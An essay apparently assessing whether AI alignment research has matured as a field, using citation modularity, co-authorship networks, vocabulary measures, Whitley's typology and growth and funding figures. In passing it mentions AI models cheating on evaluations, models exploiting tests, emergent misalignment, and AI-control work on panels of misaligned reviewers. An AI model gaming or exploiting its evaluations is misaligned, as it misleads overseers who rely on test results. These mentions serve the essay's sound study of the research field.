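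With three minor exceptions, the features place biology between the physical and social sciences, and rank molecular biology and biochemistry as harder than ecology and zoology. This fits a gradual hierarchy better than a sharp divide between natural and social science. Custom could explain some of the result. Sociologists, for example, may write long papers because their teachers did, and Fanelli and Glänzel accept that habits play a part.

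They sampled only basic research, because that is what the hierarchy makes predictions about. Alignment has a practical aim, so nobody knows how a mature alignment field should score on these features. Some of them, such as paper length, would also be useless for alignment. Machine learning conferences set page limits, so a paper's length mostly reflects where it was submitted.

### How old the references are

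The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that some sciences "metabolize" their literature faster than others. In 1970 he proposed a measure of this, now called the Price index:

Price index = references at most five years old / all references.

A paper with 40 references, 30 of them recent, scores 30/40 = 0.75. A high score is supposed to mean that researchers settle questions quickly and build on the answers, while those in softer fields keep returning to old books. Price's results seemed to match the usual ranking of disciplines closely.

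In 1976, Cole and two colleagues showed the main fault in Price's measure, which was that his results depended on how fast each literature was growing, because a growing field has more recent papers to cite. In Fanelli and Glänzel's test, the Price index was among the weakest predictors of a field's place in the hierarchy. Its effect was about 14 times its standard error, compared with 121 times for the share of books among the references. When they added mathematics and the humanities, the ratio was about 3 for the Price index and 165 for the share of books.

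AI shows how large the growth effect can be. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the main papers at five leading AI conferences and found 2,445 in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Over those nine years the conferences accepted 80,814 papers, 69,317 of them in 2020 or later. An author who chose references at random from this pool in 2025 would take about 69,317/80,814 = 0.86 of them from 2020 or later. If the conferences had accepted the same number of papers every year, that share would be 6/9 = 0.67, so growth alone adds 0.19. Both shares are too high because the pool leaves out everything before 2017, but growth would still raise the share if older papers were included. A careful author with a share of 0.75 may therefore be reaching further back than a random draw would.

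The index has a second problem when applied to alignment. A paper about a 2026 model's faults has to compare it with other current models, and a paper on emergent misalignment can hardly avoid recent references, since the effect was unknown before 2025. Such references would give alignment a high score even if its schools agreed on nothing.

A settled core could also lower the index. The 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons already counts as old in 2026, so each citation of it as common ground lowers the index. The opposite can happen when a result becomes so familiar that people stop citing it. Evans and colleagues mention Francis Galton, whom people often credit with linear regression. Papers still often use the word "regression" but rarely cite him.

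The average age of references is therefore nearly useless here. A list of the works over five years old that alignment papers still cite, showing which ones several schools cite, would be more informative.

### Whether citations cross between groups

Modularity measures how sharply a network splits into groups. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance if every member kept the same number of links. If L is the total number of links, L₁ the number inside group 1, and D₁ the number of link-ends belonging to group 1 (a link inside the group has two), then group 1 contributes

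L₁/L − (D₁/2L)²,

and the modularity, Q, is the sum over all groups.

Suppose two schools have 10 citations inside each and 2 between them, ignoring who cites whom. The 22 citations have 44 ends, 22 in each school. Each school contributes 10/22 − (22/44)² = 0.455 − 0.25 = 0.205, so Q is 0.41. If the citations between the schools rise from 2 to 10, each school contributes 10/30 − 0.25 = 0.083, and Q falls to 0.17.

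A low modularity score can occur by chance, because an algorithm usually searches for the grouping with the highest score and will find some grouping in almost any network. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) reports a modularity of 0.543 for citations among papers in a leading family of physics journals. Twenty randomly rewired versions of the network still scored between 0.18 and 0.25, so a score of 0.2 in a similar network would not be evidence of separate schools.

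Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, used modularity to test agreement on a particular question. They collected the papers on a question with a keyword search, built a citation network for each successive period, and tracked modularity over time, correcting for the growth of the literature. Modularity should be high when two camps cite mostly their own papers. It falls once scientists settle the question, because later papers cite the same results. Shwed and Bearman tried the method on settled questions, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer, and then on the safety of mobile phones and on vaccines and autism.

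*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), a later reply to critics, names three patterns. In a spiral, as in climate research, answers quickly lead to new questions. In a cycle, as in smoking research in the 1950s, the field keeps returning to old questions. In a flat pattern, as with vaccines and autism, scientists mostly respond to irrelevant attacks from outside.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman treated every citation as friendly and a missing citation as disagreement, although some citations are hostile. Shwed and Bearman answered that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones takes expert judgment, which their method was designed to avoid. That is a fair defence if the aim is an impartial method, but the objection still holds for alignment, where anyone who lists the faults of human feedback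 training has to cite the papers that introduced it. More hostile citations between schools would lower the modularity just as more cooperation would.

The result also depends on the search used to collect the papers. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) applied the method to research on the children of same-sex parents. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, which suggested a consensus. But their keywords had also collected unrelated work, such as twin studies limited to same-sex pairs. They started again from the papers cited in court briefs and a statement in a paediatrics journal, and followed the references one, two and three steps outwards. The narrowest sample had 523 papers, and the full one had more than 19,000. The curve had the same shape, but the narrower the sample, the later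 the consensus seemed to arrive. Modularity cannot show what the researchers had agreed on, so adams and Light had to read the most cited papers to find out.

Falling modularity doesn't mean the same thing at every scale. Fanelli and Glänzel linked papers that shared references and found higher modularity in the harder sciences, where many small groups each worked on a clearly defined problem. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that modularity rose over two decades but dropped sharply in the late 1990s, just after the journals began labelling articles by discipline. A change in how journals label articles may therefore be enough to change modularity.

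These findings are compatible if modularity measures division whatever its cause, since researchers can divide into rival camps that answer the same question differently or into specialties that share out the work. For a single question, falling modularity is reasonable evidence of agreement. For a whole field, it could mean that rival schools have merged, while rising modularity could mean that a mature field has specialised.

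Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, found both movements in one of the three fields they studied. The fields were superstring theory, higher-order network science (the study of networks whose links join three or more things at once), and graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning. For each field, they took the outside literature it draws on and linked two cited papers whenever a third paper cited both. They then calculated the modularity for overlapping three-year periods, and repeated each calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the citing papers to see how far the result depended on a few of them.

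In superstring theory, modularity fell in the mid-1980s, when a 1984 discovery by Green and Schwarz set off the first superstring revolution. This is good evidence for the method because historians had dated the change without using it. In graph representation learning, modularity fell steadily from 2017 to 2021 and then rose until 2024, which Nakajima and colleagues interpret as a young field dividing into specialties after it had formed.

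In higher-order network science, modularity was 0.82 for papers before 2020 and 0.55 afterwards. One review article, published in 2020, accounted for most of the drop. When Nakajima and colleagues looked only at resamples without it, about 20% of the decline in the 2018–2020 period remained. The review linked physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience by citing work from all four. A large survey of alignment would also lower the modularity of alignment's citation network, whether or not the schools it describes had changed their views.

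All three fields had succeeded, and Nakajima and colleagues describe their method as a way to characterise a field's emergence in retrospect. They did not test it on a field that failed to come together, so nobody knows how often it gives false positives.

A dominant laboratory can also look like consensus. Go back to the two schools with a modularity of 0.41, and add one influential paper from a frontier laboratory. Five papers from each school cite it. If the new paper joins school A, then A has 15 internal links, B has 10, and 7 run between them. The 32 links have 64 ends, 37 in A and 27 in B, so

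Q = 25/32 − (37² + 27²)/64² = 0.78 − 0.51 = 0.27.

The modularity of the citation network has dropped by a third, though the two schools cite each other no more than before. Both may be citing the laboratory only because it built the model they study.

The databases add a further bias, because OpenAlex and the Web of Science, which many of these studies use, index scholarly publications and miss most forum posts and company blogs. In 2022 the foundations school published mostly on the forum. A network that leaves out that school makes the field look more united than it was.

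### When scattered authors join up

Citing a paper takes little effort, but writing one together takes months and at least a working agreement on methods. In 2009 Bettencourt and his colleagues found that when a field takes shape, its small separate groups of co-authors join into one large network, where chains of co-authors connect most of the field's authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) extended this finding to nine fields in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, and they compare the change to a liquid beginning to boil.

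The change depends on how the number of co-authorship links, E, grows with the number of authors, N:

E = cN^α,

where c and α differ between fields. If α is above 1, links grow faster than authors. For nanotechnology c was 0.07 and α was 1.36. The formula gives about 840 links for 1,000 authors, or 1.7 co-authors each on average, and about 19,300 links for 10,000 authors, or 3.9 each. The first figure is probably too low, because the formula tends to understate links in small networks. Of the fields in the earlier study, only cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, had an α of about 1. As people joined it, they did not become better connected.

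The fields joined up at very different sizes:

| Field | α | Authors when the clusters joined |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 |

The forum essay's estimate of about 400 people working on AI safety around the end of 2022 falls in the middle of this range, so the field's size doesn't show whether it had joined into one large connected group. A judge would have to draw the network at both dates. As a rough benchmark from established fields, *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that the largest connected group held 80% or 90% of authors in most of the databases it examined, though fewer in computer science.

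Bettencourt and Kaiser think the change in the co-authorship network happens because a field's researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods. In alignment it could happen without that. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links between co-authors, so the 2024 list of foundational challenges by Anwar and colleagues, with 42 authors, created 861. People can write a list of unsolved problems together while disagreeing about the solutions. Hiring can also link laboratories, because researchers keep their links to old co-authors when they move.

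Forum posts can make the field look less connected than it is, because many have a single author, who then appears in the coauthorship network without any links. Two people at rival companies may also use the same method every day but never be allowed to write a paper together. An analyst could correct for long author lists by leaving out papers with more than, say, ten authors and checking whether the large network remains.

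### Words instead of citations

Some researchers have tried to measure agreement from the texts a field produces. Earlier measures used the length of doctoral dissertations, which tend to be shorter in hard fields, and the share of journal pages given to graphs. Evans and colleagues built three measures from the words in titles and abstracts, using a 5% sample of the articles in eight disciplines from 1991 to 2011 (167,959 articles).

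The first, consensus, is high when a discipline concentrates on relatively few words. If a word makes up a share p of all the words used, and the vocabulary has V different words, then

consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p log p.

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the words are spread, and log V is its largest possible value. If a field has a vocabulary of four words and uses each a quarter of the time, consensus is 0. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, H is 0.94 and log V is 1.39 (in natural logarithms), so consensus is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

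The second measure, rapid discovery, is how much of the vocabulary changes from one three-year period to the next. When two periods each use 1,000 different words and share 600, the score is 1 − 600/1,000 = 0.4. The third, stability, also compares consecutive periods but counts how often each word occurs, so a field scores highly if it keeps using its main words heavily. A paradigm should produce all three at once, with a lasting core of common terms and many rarer terms that are soon replaced.

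Natural sciences scored higher than social sciences on all three measures. The consensus measure ranked the disciplines roughly in their traditional order, but the turnover measure did not. Biology and chemistry changed their vocabulary faster than physics, and sociology and political science changed theirs faster than economics and psychology. Evans and colleagues found that the three measures were related closely enough to reflect one underlying quality, which they called paradigmaticness.

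Sample size may have affected the scores. In the first period, the physics sample had 452,734 words and the sociology sample 18,417. A larger sample picks up more rare words, which can raise log V faster than H and make agreement in the field look higher. Evans and colleagues got similar results from broader samples, so size probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But alignment has grown quickly, so a comparison of 2022 with 2026 would have to draw the same number of words from each year.

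This approach is especially useful for alignment because it doesn't need a citation index. Evans and colleagues point out that their measures would work on text collected from the internet, so a study of alignment could include forum posts and company blogs as well as conference papers.

Shared vocabulary is hard to interpret as a sign of agreement among alignment researchers. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword at their five conferences up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. Alignment researchers also moved to language models, so their abstracts must now share many words that they did not share in 2022, such as "prompt" and "fine-tuning". Some of the apparent consensus would therefore reflect a change across machine learning. Turnover in vocabulary would also be high, partly because each new model has a new name. People can also use one word for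 different things, as Jha and colleagues' three meanings of "alignment" show, and this would look like agreement in a word count.

### What the existing counts show

None of the studies above applied its measure to alignment. The nearest attempt to map the subfields of AI is *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which calculated twelve indicators for 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It divided AI into five subfields, such as computer vision and language processing, and alignment was not one of them.

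Studies of alignment and AI safety as fields have mostly produced counts. Kirchner and colleagues, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and Arb Research each mapped the field and reported totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also counts AI safety papers. These totals don't form a series, because each uses its own definition and sources.

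Even a consistent series of paper counts would show only growth, which can happen without a paradigm. Cold fusion, for example, attracted many papers for a while. Alignment's paper count could also grow while its share of AI research fell. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban followed accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, about 2.3 times as many, so alignment's share would have fallen if its papers had only doubled in that time.

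Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% homophily between safety and ethics is the closest thing to a consensus measure. Subtracting the roughly 51% expected by chance gives a modularity of about 0.33. But the number describes co-authorship between two fields over a single span of years. It doesn't measure whether the schools inside alignment use one another's work, or whether they do so more than in 2022.

### A study of alignment

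A study using existing methods could answer this. It would follow Nakajima and colleagues where possible and depart from them where alignment is unusual.

1. **Collect the papers from a core set.** Start with a few dozen works that each school names as its own, and follow their references outwards, as adams and Light did. Treat a link in a forum post or company report as a citation. Take everything from 2021–2022 and from 2025–2026, so that the periods don't overlap, and repeat the analysis with the wide boundary that includes robust classification.
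2. **Build two networks.** Nakajima and colleagues left a field's own papers out of the network, because they wanted to see the outside literature it drew on. For alignment this would show whether the schools read the same machine learning and mathematics. To see whether they use one another's results, a second network has to contain the alignment papers themselves.
3. **Calculate the modularity of each.** Resample the citing papers 1,000 times, and compare the scores with those of randomly rewired networks of the same size. Nakajima and colleagues count a fall as large if the earlier score is the higher one in roughly three-quarters of all comparisons between resamples from the two periods.
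4. **Remove the likely culprits.** Take out Anthropic's papers, then OpenAI's, then Google DeepMind's, then the surveys and the papers with very long author lists, and calculate the score again each time.
5. **Read a sample of the citations between schools.** Two people could each sort 300 of them into "uses the result", "mentions it" and "disputes it". This brings back the expert judgment that Shwed and Bearman wanted to avoid, but only for a few hundred sentences, and readers can check it.
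6. **Measure a comparison field.** Do the same for general research on language models, with equal numbers of words for the text measures, so that changes in the whole of AI don't count as changes in alignment.

The fifth step matters most. Modularity has probably fallen since 2022 because so much of the field moved to language models and began studying the same few systems. That alone would be weak evidence of a paradigm. The evidence would be much stronger if, among citations between schools, the share that use the cited result had also risen, with theorists building on experiments and experimenters on theorems.

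Alignment's modularity may instead have risen, as it did in graph representation learning after 2021, with interpretability, evaluations and control becoming separate specialties. The study would then have to use the sample of citations to determine whether these specialties still rely on a common set of earlier results or whether researchers in each have stopped reading the others' work.

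## Classifying alignment in Whitley's scheme of scientific fields

The sociologist Richard Whitley thought that some sciences stay loosely organised permanently. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984, second edition 2000), he replaced the single scale from immature to mature with several kinds of science. If researchers in alignment's different specialties have stopped reading one another's work, a follower of Kuhn would suspect that the field has no paradigm yet, but on Whitley's view it may be one of the sciences that stay loosely organised.

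Whitley treated a science as an organisation whose members work for reputation. Researchers publish, colleagues judge the results, and a good reputation leads to jobs and grants. Colleagues who control reputations can therefore influence what others work on and how. This influence is much stronger in some fields than in others.

Gläser, Laudel and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes*, point out that most research inspired by Kuhn had assumed that all fields converge on one way of working. Banville and Landry made a similar complaint about the study of information systems in organisations in *Can the field of MIS be disciplined?* (1989), where they argued that most observers of the field held a "monistic view of science". *Paradigm lost. paradigm gained*, a much later reply, offers a different interpretation of Kuhn. *Crisis in the IS Field?* (2003) still described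 information systems as a "fragmented adhocracy", Whitley's name for the loosest kind of science, and took this as a possible sign of crisis. A field can evidently stay in that condition for a long time.

### Uncertainty and dependence

Whitley compared fields by how uncertain the work is and how much researchers depend on one another. He divided each of these in two.

Technical task uncertainty is high when results are ambiguous and methods are personal and hard to write down. For example, two researchers who interview managers about a failed merger may reach different explanations, and neither can give the other exact instructions for interviewing. Two chemists who measure the melting point of the same pure compound, by contrast, should get the same number.

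Strategic task uncertainty is uncertainty about which problems matter, how to approach them, and which work will earn a reputation. Researchers searching for the gene behind an inherited disease know what they are looking for and that colleagues will credit whoever finds it. A historian of a medieval town could study its trade, its churches or its plagues, and can't be sure which will interest other historians. Strategic uncertainty can be high even when technical uncertainty is low. Pfeffer (1993) quotes an earlier essay in which Whitley said that where techniques are standardised, the importance of results "may remain vague and subject to disputes".

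Functional dependence is the extent to which researchers must use their colleagues' results, ideas and procedures to make a contribution that those colleagues accept. A chemist who designs a new drug starts from reactions that other people have published, while a literary critic can publish a respected reading of a novel without using anyone else's work.

Strategic dependence is the extent to which researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem and approach are important. It is high for a physicist who must convince a committee to grant time on the only suitable particle accelerator, and low for a botanist who needs only a notebook and a hillside.

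### Seven kinds of field

Rating each of the four as high or low gives 16 combinations. Whitley thought only seven were likely to be stable.

| Type | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Whitley's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented adhocracy | high | high | low | low | Management studies |
| Polycentric oligarchy | high | high | low | high | British social anthropology |
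| Partitioned bureaucracy | high | low | low | high | Economics in Britain and America |
| Professional adhocracy | low | high | high | low | Biomedical research, engineering, artificial intelligence |
| Polycentric profession | low | high | high | high | Experimental physiology |
| Technologically integrated bureaucracy | low | low | high | low | Twentieth-century chemistry |
| Conceptually integrated bureaucracy | low | low | high | high | Physics after 1945 |

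According to *A fragmented adhocracy* (2013), a blog post on Whitley's types, researchers in a fragmented adhocracy such as management studies pursue scattered goals, use fairly ordinary language, and keep close ties to practitioners. In a polycentric oligarchy, a few leaders each run a school. A partitioned bureaucracy has an agreed theoretical core, which it keeps separate from the messier applied work. Members of a professional adhocracy share standard skills but use them for many purposes, while in a polycentric profession, rival schools with the same skills compete over the purposes. Researchers coordinate their work through shared equipment in a technologically integrated bureaucracy and through shared theory in a conceptually integrated one.

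In all seven types, technical uncertainty and functional dependence have opposite ratings. This makes sense because researchers can't safely build on ambiguous results and have good reason to build on clear ones. This rule cuts the sixteen possible combinations to eight. The one that isn't among the seven types would be a field where results are ambiguous and researchers don't have to persuade each other, yet they all agree on the goals, and it is hard to see what would keep them in agreement.

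Whitley's classification of AI describes the field in the early 1980s, when researchers shared programming skills but disagreed about what intelligence was. His rating of low strategic dependence fits DARPA's undemanding grants in those years. His rating of low technical uncertainty fits less well, because although researchers could tell whether a program ran, no experiment could show which school was right.

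AI changed type after that. Once DARPA's speech contests, and later the image benchmarks, defined what counted as progress, strategic uncertainty fell, and mainstream machine learning came to look more like a technologically integrated bureaucracy. So anyone classifying alignment shouldn't assume that a field keeps its type, or that alignment has inherited the type Whitley gave to AI.

### How Vakkari classified library science

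In *What characterizes LIS as a fragmenting discipline?*, Vakkari (2024) applied the scheme to library and information science (LIS). Earlier writers had called the whole discipline a fragmented adhocracy. Vakkari agreed, but thought that two of its five sub-fields were technologically integrated bureaucracies.

One of them is information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. For decades its researchers have tested search methods on shared collections, each with documents, requests and a record of which documents are relevant to each request. In a lecture in 2000, Stephen Robertson, a leading figure in the field, said that any part of a retrieval system "stands or falls by its effect on performance". Researchers therefore know what to work on and can compare their results, so uncertainty is low. Dependence is high because they have to use one another's tests and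 methods.

The other is scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. Its researchers mostly work from large citation databases, which limit the questions they can ask and the kind of answer they can give. Studies of library services, information seeking and the context of library work have no comparable shared equipment, so Vakkari left them classified as fragmented adhocracies.

He then looked for numbers to support the argument. Researchers who agree on problems and methods should use fewer kinds of method, so he compared the share of articles that used the two most common research strategies in each sub-field. The table below shows the sums of the percentages he gives.

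| Sub-field | Vakkari's type | 1985 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of library work | Fragmented adhocracy | no data | 50% | 59% |
| Library services | Fragmented adhocracy | 53% | 62% | 46% |
| Information seeking | Fragmented adhocracy | 78% | 64% | 61% |
| Information retrieval | Technologically integrated bureaucracy | 60% | 77% | 48% |
| Scientometrics | Technologically integrated bureaucracy | 60% | 71% | 63% |

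The two technologically integrated sub-fields had the highest shares only in 2005. Vakkari acknowledges this and relies partly on a weaker observation, that retrieval and scientometrics mostly use strategies, such as citation analysis, that are tied to particular equipment, while the other three sub-fields mostly use surveys and conceptual work.

The indicator probably failed because it measured whether researchers used the same kind of method, not whether they depended on one another. In 1985, 67% of the articles on information seeking used surveys, but surveys with different questions can be unrelated. In 2015, retrieval research was split between experiments and mathematical work, but researchers in both groups may still have relied on the same test collections. A better indicator would be the share of papers that use a dataset, tool or result made by another group.

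Vakkari also treated mutual dependence as one quantity, so low uncertainty and high dependence fit both technologically and conceptually integrated bureaucracies, which differ only in strategic dependence. He chose between them by arguing that the work in both sub-fields is practical and not very theoretical. A classification of alignment should rate all four variables, because the field's parts are hardest to place on the two strategic ones.

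### Rating three parts of alignment

The parts of alignment to rate are interpretability, the training and evaluation of models, and the mathematical theory of agents. This list divides alignment by subject matter, but departments and employers may group people differently. For example, psychology at the University of Copenhagen moved from the humanities to the social sciences in about 2002 (Hjørland 2007, *Social organization of knowledge*). Some alignment researchers also work on more than one part.

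The ratings can't be very precise. Gläser and colleagues point out that researchers have no scale for reporting how much they depend on others, and that a field's technical uncertainty is an average over many projects that may differ a lot. The ratings here are therefore comparisons with Whitley's examples. A question mark means a reasonable judge could reverse the rating.

| Part of alignment | Year | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Type |
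|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2022 | high | high | low? | low | Fragmented adhocracy |
| Interpretability | 2026 | high? | high | high | low? | None of the seven |
| Training and evaluation | 2022 | low | high | high | low | Professional adhocracy |
| Training and evaluation | 2026 | low? | high | high | low? | Professional adhocracy |
| Theory of agents | 2022 | high | high | low | low? | Fragmented adhocracy |
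| Theory of agents | 2026 | high? | high | low | low? | Fragmented adhocracy |

**Interpretability.** Functional dependence has risen. In 2022 researchers had no common benchmark for deciding whether an explanation of a model was right, and they could publish without using much of one another's work. By 2026 they were borrowing heavily. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used sparse autoencoders to explain emergent misalignment, and other groups tested the autoencoders themselves. Technical uncertainty is still high, because two autoencoders trained on the same data can find mostly different features. Some procedures are standard enough that ARENA can teach linear probes in a day or two with automatic tests, but Whitley's definition also covers what the results mean. Strategic uncertainty is also high, since Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on a tool that other groups were still using.

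Interpretability combines high technical uncertainty with high functional dependence, which is not one of Whitley's stable combinations. If he was right, the specialty should move to a different one. Researchers could make their results more reliable, perhaps with benchmarks that have known answers, and interpretability would become a professional adhocracy like the training work. Or they could stop trusting one another's results, and it would become a fragmented adhocracy again.

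**Training and evaluation.** By 2022 learning from human comparisons was standard enough for other researchers to reuse it on language models, which justifies rating technical uncertainty low and functional dependence high. Strategic uncertainty was high because many people in the foundations school didn't think the method addressed the real problem. In 2026 functional dependence is still high, since studies reuse one another's training data and grading instructions. Strategic uncertainty has come down a little, as the main agendas now include many of the same topics. But strategic uncertainty is still much higher than in information retrieval, because nobody ranks those topics with any authority and researchers can choose from dozens of safety benchmarks.

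Technical uncertainty is the rating most open to dispute because it varies so much within the field. Anthropic's automated researchers trained a small model to be less sycophantic and got a score that others could check, but METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. An average rating wouldn't describe either case. If models become better at recognising and exploiting tests, technical uncertainty could rise until people can no longer build on evaluation results, even though the software and procedures are more standardised than in 2022.

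**Theory of agents.** In 2022 the agendas were small and personal, and results were mostly proposals about how to define agency and similar concepts. By 2026 more of the work consisted of theorems. Technical uncertainty is still better rated high than low. Any mathematician can check a theorem, which favors a low rating, but much depends on choosing the right definitions, and no procedure exists for choosing them.

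Theorists also use fairly little of one another's work. The paper extending an earlier theorem about world models is an exception, but one paper doesn't justify a high rating for functional dependence. Strategic dependence is harder to judge. In 2022 a handful of people wrote a large part of the foundations cluster, and if newcomers needed their approval to get jobs or grants, the theory of agents was a polycentric oligarchy. The Alignment Journal could also increase strategic dependence if it becomes the one place where theorists have to publish, but it is too new to have changed much yet.

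Of the twelve ratings, only the functional dependence of interpretability changed between 2022 and 2026. A two-level scale hides smaller changes, which is one reason Gläser and colleagues replaced Whitley's variables with a longer list.

### Tools, employers and funders

Whitley named three conditions that affect uncertainty and dependence, all of them unusual in alignment: whether a field sets its own standards of competence, how few people control the means of doing and publishing research, and how many different audiences researchers can address.

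Shared tools should raise functional dependence, since researchers who run their tests in Inspect or reuse a published dataset rely on other people's procedures. But Gläser and colleagues add that shared methods create strong dependence only if they also keep changing. Researchers who all use one stable tool can ignore what their colleagues do with it. The same applies to the objects they study, so researchers have to keep up when a shared object changes often.

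Alignment researchers study the same few models. These change every few months, mostly because companies release new products, not because other alignment researchers make discoveries. An interpretability researcher who has to start again on a new model depends on the company that trained it. This isn't functional dependence in Whitley's sense, because it doesn't require reading any colleague's paper.

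German automotive engineering shows what can happen when companies have this much influence. It was the only one of the four fields Gläser and colleagues compared where firms had a great deal of authority over research goals. Research groups collaborated only with firms and depended little on one another through theories and objects. Alignment is better placed in one respect, because outside researchers can study the same open models, whereas the automotive engineers mostly worked on different objects.

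Employers have a more direct effect on strategic dependence. Someone at a frontier laboratory who wants computing power for a project has to persuade a manager that the project matters, and few other employers can offer as much computing power. Philanthropic funders have similar power over many people outside the companies. This would raise strategic dependence if managers and grant-makers judged projects on behalf of the field, but if they judge on behalf of a company or donor, the field has lost some control over its own standards. An engineer can be promoted for a monitoring system that no one at another company reads about. Whitley's scheme describes that engineer's work poorly because it assumes that researchers mainly want the good opinion of their peers.

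Fleck's *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), published in a yearbook that Whitley co-edited, traced how a small group of founders and their laboratories came to dominate early AI. The research needed computers that few universities could afford, and in America DARPA paid for them at a few favoured centres. Access to frontier models and computing power now plays a similar part in alignment.

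The early AI establishment controlled much of the money and equipment, but its members never agreed on what they were trying to build. McCarthy and Minsky each had a well-funded laboratory and could pursue his own research direction. Concentrated resources can therefore make newcomers depend on a few leaders without making the leaders depend on one another. In alignment, three or four large companies could each support a separate school for years. Strategic dependence would then be high inside each company and low across the field, which is why the low ratings for interpretability and training in 2026 have question marks.

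### Specialising or falling apart

The sociologist Stephan Fuchs used Whitley's variables in 1993 to explain how fields change, and Vakkari applied his theory to library science. Where uncertainty is low and dependence is high, researchers compete hard because they are all trying to solve the same problems. Some escape the competition by claiming a new topic, and the field specialises, though the new specialty keeps most of the original field's commitments. Where uncertainty is high and dependence is low, researchers have little reason to stay together, and the field fragments into groups that don't use one another's findings.

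Specialisation and fragmentation can look alike from outside a field. In information retrieval, people who wanted to study human searchers set up their own symposium in 2006 and a larger conference in 2016, which Vakkari counts as specialisation. Research on information literacy, the skill of finding and judging information, also got its own journal and conferences, but he gives it as an example of fragmentation. So the launch of the Alignment Journal and the ILIAD conferences doesn't show which of the two is happening to the theory of agents.

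Vakkari's account also suggests that alignment may lose its best-organised part. By 2015, about half of the research on information retrieval came from computer scientists and about a fifth from library scholars. Computer science departments had the courses and jobs, and they increasingly set the standards. Machine learning has already taken over training from human feedback in this way. If it takes over evaluation as well, the research still called alignment will look more fragmented, even if no part of the research has got worse.

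For now, interpretability and training look like specialties of one field, because researchers in one use the other's results. The theory of agents looks more like a fragment. Researchers in AI control could test the theorem about panels of misaligned reviewers on panels of language models. If they do, and the theorists revise their assumptions in response, the two groups will have started to depend on each other.

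## Whether growth paid for by philanthropy shows maturity

Whitley's types are hard to assign, but nobody doubts that more people work on alignment than in 2022. It is tempting to treat this growth as the wider world's verdict on the research. The argument would go like this:

1. Fields gain posts, institutes and students when their results convince people.
2. Alignment has gained posts, institutes and students.
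3. So alignment's results have convinced people.

Growth in a field's institutions shows maturity only if fields gain institutions solely because of their results. That is roughly true when a university has to choose. A dean with one post and five departments asking for it will want to know what each field has found out, and will ask people outside the field. A donor who wants to prevent AI disasters doesn't compare alignment with organic chemistry. The donor pays because the problem looks important and few people are working on it, and that reason can be strongest when the field has found out least. So when a donor pays for institutions before there are results, their growth mostly shows that the donor thinks the problem is important and neglected.

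A field's results may be good even if donors paid for its growth, but that growth isn't evidence that they are. How much this objection matters depends on how much of the growth donors paid for.

### How much the field has grown

Most counts cover AI safety as a whole, not alignment alone. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and similar work. For September 2025 he estimated 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in the other group. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

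Technical research therefore doubled in three years while the other work grew fivefold. Of the 700 people the field added, 400 don't do technical research, so more than half of the growth is weak evidence about research results, regardless of who paid for it.

The estimates could be too high or too low. One reader objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which misses many academics who do the same work without the label. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the Centre worked on relevant topics. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

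For an analysis posted on an online forum, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences, and picked out those about AI safety. It found 48 in 2022, or 1.0% of the total, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Safety research has therefore grown much faster than machine learning as a whole. The compilers say that the line between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy, but that is unlikely to account for an eightfold rise in share.

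Training programmes have grown too. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The applications show that students want to enter the field, but donors pay for the programme and for the jobs that many applicants hope to get.

### Who pays

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, gives figures, many of them estimates, for the main donors.

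| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
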